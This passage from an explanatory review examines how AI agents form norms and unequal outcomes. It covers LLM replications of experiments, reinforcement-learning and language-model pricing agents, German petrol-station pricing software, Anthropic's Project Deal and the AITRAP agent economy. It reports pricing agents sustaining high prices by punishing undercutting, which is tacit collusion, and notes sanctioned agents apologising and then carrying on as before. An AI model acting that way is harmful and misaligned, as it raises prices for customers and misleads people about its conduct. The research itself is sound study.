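In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used groups of AI agents to repeat a veil-of-ignorance experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which each group must agree on a principle for distributing income. Like the human groups, the AI groups favoured a compromise, which was to guarantee a minimum income and then maximise the total.

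The AI groups chose the compromise much more uniformly than the human groups did. Similarly, under the warning in the road game, 98 of 100 GPT agents took the recommended road on fewer than a tenth of days, while people ranged from usually taking it to usually avoiding it. If the members of a group share one model, their agreement gives a principle less independent support than the same number of human votes would.

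The agents' judgements also depended significantly on the model and on the language in which the researchers described each agent's character. Deck and colleagues warn against treating agreement with human opinion as proof that a judgement is ethically right. Endorsing a principle is also different from acting on it. An agent that supports a guaranteed minimum behind the veil may not give anything up once it knows it has the better position.

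### How far the prompts determine the results

In most of these experiments, researchers told the agents what to care about. Ashery and colleagues instructed them to maximise points, and Horiguchi and colleagues assigned them bold and vengeful characters. In the road game, every prompt included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the costly avoidance. Anagnou and Salge argue that when experimenters supply the stakes, the outcomes follow largely from the payoffs and are weak evidence of what the models would otherwise value.

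This objection is strong against the finding that conventions form at all, because the naming game rewards agents for matching. It is weaker where the payoffs do not explain the agents' behaviour. Groups came to favour particular letters even though no letter earned more points than another, and agents stayed on their roads even though switching would have shortened their travel times. The objection is also weaker against comparisons within a study, which hold most of the prompt constant. The two road messages differed by one sentence, which therefore caused the difference in travel times under those instructions, although its effect might be smaller under others.

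Models may also recognise a game from their training text. Anagnou and Salge raise this concern about a simulation of the El Farol bar problem, a well-known puzzle in which a bar is enjoyable only if it is not too crowded. Removing the name "El Farol" from the prompt did not change the agents' behaviour, but a model could still recognise the problem's structure. The concern applies especially to the veil-of-ignorance study, because the original experiment is influential and its result may appear in the training text. Recognition explains less about the road and server games, where the agents failed to follow the textbook solution of spreading out.

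Researchers have tried to reduce both problems, for instance by hiding the payoffs, as Gupta and colleagues did, or by using arbitrary rules, as in NormGym. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which two software agents run separate services and one can assign computing capacity to the other. The manual explains the command for this without suggesting that the agent might give anything away, and the prompt tells the agent only to do what the situation calls for, so any generosity would have to come from the model's own tendencies.

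Anagnou and Salge propose comparing open-ended instructions of this kind with explicit payoffs, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning to find out which stage of training produced a tendency. They also recommend measuring what agents do rather than what they say, since a sanctioned agent may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before.

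## What has been observed in deployed systems

For decades, airlines and hotels have used software to set prices, and newer programs learn from the results of the prices they set. These programs optimize only for their owner's profit, much like the self-interested learners in the orchard. Companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so economists began by studying such programs in simulated markets.

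### What pricing programs learn in simulation

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two reinforcement learners sell similar products. In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices after seeing what both charged in the period before. The cheaper seller attracts more customers, but not all of them. The sellers start by choosing at random, cannot communicate and know nothing about the market in advance. Calvano and colleagues measured the result by

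Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

where π is a seller's average profit, πN its profit under ordinary competition and πM its profit if both sellers charged the price a monopolist would choose. If competition brings 10 and monopoly 20, a Δ of 85% means a profit of 18.5. The sellers reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), a replication, confirmed that range.

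The sellers may charge high prices because they follow a norm or because they have not discovered that a lower price would earn them more. To distinguish these explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the seller that was forced to cut its price earned less profit than it would have otherwise. Sellers without memory, which could not punish a price cut, charged close to competitive prices.

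A short price war is enough to make undercutting unprofitable. In the four-seller version of this market in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each seller earns 0.20 per period if all of them charge the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts the others to 1.50 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. If everyone then prices competitively, it earns 0.08 per period, which is 0.12 less than at the monopoly price. Two periods of price war therefore cost it 0.24, more than it gained by undercutting.

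The sellers in these simulations have a norm backed by sanctions, but it only partly fits the definition of an exploitative norm. All the sellers gain from it and the customers lose, but the customers don't set prices, so they don't sustain the norm as the light agents do when they ask for 30. They do resemble the light agents in that a customer who is alone in refusing the price goes without the product. Total welfare also falls. In Lee's market, about 24% of potential customers buy nothing at the monopoly price, compared with 2% under competition.

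*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices among learners of this kind can emerge without communication or shared data and then last forever. But they form slowly. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. More sellers also weakened the effect, with Δ falling from 85% for two to 64% for three and 56% for four.

Other learning methods often lead to competition. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 21 pairings without one particular algorithm, 20 had competitive prices after ten million periods.

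### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened after pricing software that learns became widely available to stations in 2017.

The reports do not show which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in pricing, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, according to a summary of the study by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

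Stations may also have adopted the software because of local conditions that affected their profits anyway. To separate the software's effect from the effect of those conditions, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new software, but its decision to do so should not depend on the circumstances of one station.

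Measured this way, adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%, though the increase depended on who else had adopted. The table shows the results of a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues.

| Stations in the postcode | Adopters | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

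The published study extends the finding to areas with three stations, where margins also rose only if all three adopted algorithmic pricing. Clark and Ershov put the increase in these small markets at almost 40%. Other sources, such as the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), cite 28%, which comes from the first version of the study, which Assad and her colleagues released in 2020.

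Better demand prediction alone does not explain the higher margins, because stations without rivals and lone adopters should then have gained too. Two further findings suggest that the programs learned a norm. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise.

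This evidence is less direct than Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Researchers cannot force a real station to cut its price, and they saw only the prices, not the pricing programs. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same software. If the stations had, a shared program or pool of data may have coordinated prices without any norm between independent learners. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the brands or the software companies.

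The best-known court cases also allege central coordination. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords coordinated rents through a program that pooled their private data. Such a case concerns an alleged arrangement between companies, so it is not evidence that learners formed a norm by themselves.

In online retail, automated pricing initially lowered prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that sellers who began using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by about 10%. Software companies then developed strategies that regularly raise the price to encourage rivals to follow, and these strategies brought prices back up. Designers were partly responsible for this pattern because they programmed the software to initiate price increases.

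### Language models as sellers

Software vendors now offer plans for language-model agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve. The recent evidence on how such agents would compete comes from simulated markets. Lee had the cheapest model from each of four companies set prices for 200 periods, with as little reasoning as possible. Lee prompted the agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination.

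Four Claude agents together reached a Δ of 79%, four Gemini agents reached 72%, and DeepSeek agents reached 24%. GPT agents earned no more than they would have under competition, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Both the agents and their customers did badly, so the outcome was inefficient rather than exploitative.

When Lee mixed the models, profits were unequal among the sellers as well. Gemini agents opened with the highest prices and tended to keep them high. Their rivals charged a few cents less and won more customers. Gemini agents responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee chose models of similar size and cost, so he attributes the differences to the models' strategic tendencies more than to their capability. The experiment does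 not show whether a Gemini agent would have earned more by undercutting its rivals, so it cannot establish whether the norm kept Gemini's prices high.

Small choices in how a company sets up its agent can also determine the result. In Bichler and colleagues' market, language-model agents kept prices high if they saw the full list of past prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw only a summary, and updated a range of possible prices every 25 periods, moved towards competition when they faced each other. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt might therefore not know how the agent would behave.

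### Agents that trade for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy, and each person had a $100 budget. The agents bargained in ordinary language without consulting the employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

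Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants did not know about this difference.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
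| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, not significant |
| Owner's satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher, not significant |

The average price was about $20, so each price difference was roughly an eighth of the average. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Anthropic notes that because the agents chose whom to trade with, the price estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

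People with the weaker agent mostly did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. After seeing the results of all the runs, 17 of them ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. That split could easily be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

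Anthropic assigned the models at random, so capability is a convincing explanation for the unequal results. In the bargaining models, by contrast, equally capable agents end up with unequal shares. The experiment did not show that a norm had formed. If one had, traders would have learned to expect concessions from certain people, and an Opus agent that took over for one of those people would have faced the same poor terms. Anthropic did not test this, and a week may be too short for such expectations to form.

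Nobody in the experiment lost money by having a weaker agent, because the employees carried out only the deals from a run in which everyone had Opus. They were also volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues. Markets between strangers could produce larger gaps, or people might watch their agents more closely when more is at stake.

### An economy of 22 agents

*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) studies AITRAP, a public platform that opened in October 2026. Its 22 agents, each using a different language model, earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. The agents wrote about 96,000 steps in the platform's first ten days or so.

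On October 19, the four leading agents held 97.2% of all activity points, the platform's measure of each agent's contribution. By October 25, their share had fallen to 49.4%, while the top ten still held at least 92%. During that week, the platform changed its tax on earnings, its rewards for different kinds of steps, and how some agents chose their next action.

Lei and Lei calculated Gini indices only for the days after these changes. On October 22, the index was 0.58 for activity points and 0.745 for the number of steps written. Earlier, when four of the 22 agents held 97.2% of activity points, the index for activity points must have been at least 0.972 − 4/22 = 0.79, so the distribution had become less unequal by the time they measured it.

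The choice of measure also changes who appears to be ahead, as four agents' results on October 25 show.

| Agent | Steps written | Activity points |
|---|---|---|
| traeglm | 33,952 | 20,141 |
| agentglm | 2,928 | 18,907 |
| qwenwork | 8 | 7,782 |
| mulerun_sa_v3 | 3,533 | 178 |

An agent can score highly with few steps if others build on them. In addition, 10% of the basic reward for a new step goes to the agent whose step it continues. Some agents thus benefit from others' work, but under a rule that the platform's designers wrote, not a norm that the agents developed.

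Even the agents' shared habits may come from the software. About 73% of the actions Lei and Lei sampled extended an existing line of reasoning, but until the day before the sample, the platform had programmed some of the agents to prefer this action. Six of the 22 agents also appeared inactive on October 25, and inactive agents increase measured inequality even when nobody exploits them.

Capability may explain part of the inequality, but the study cannot show how much, because the agents differed in their models, how they chose actions and how active they were. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, also runs the platform, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The paper's archive does not include the data for October 19 or October 25, so other researchers cannot check the fall from 97.2% to 49.4%.

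The published rules do not reliably show what the agents were responding to. The platform announced a tenfold reward for continuing long chains, but only 36 of 354 steps that met the four conditions Lei and Lei had found in the code earned the bonus. An agent that learned the rules by reading them would have misjudged which behaviour was rewarded.

### What field data cannot show without a comparison group

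Field data from a single system do not show how its agents would have fared under other rules. On AITRAP, the leading agents' share might have fallen because of the new rewards, the new tax, the reprogrammed agents or because other agents were catching up after the launch. A second copy of the platform under the old rules could have shown whether the share would have fallen without the rule changes. In Germany, stations whose rivals had not adopted the software provided a similar comparison. Without them, researchers could not have ruled out that a rise in margins after 2017 came from a change in demand that affected every station.

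A comparison group can show what caused an unequal outcome, but not why agents keep to the behaviour that produces it. Project Deal used random assignment, the strongest kind of comparison, and still gave no evidence of a norm. To identify a norm, researchers also need to see what happens to an agent that deviates. In the German study, they could only observe how stations reacted to price cuts that happened to occur, and neighbouring stations may cut prices because of the same local conditions rather than in response to each other.

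The systems researchers can observe are also unlikely to be typical. Germany's reporting rule made the petrol study possible, but it also gives pricing programs every rival's price immediately, which makes undercutting easier to detect and punish. Margins might rise less in markets where prices are harder to see, but researchers have the least data on those markets.
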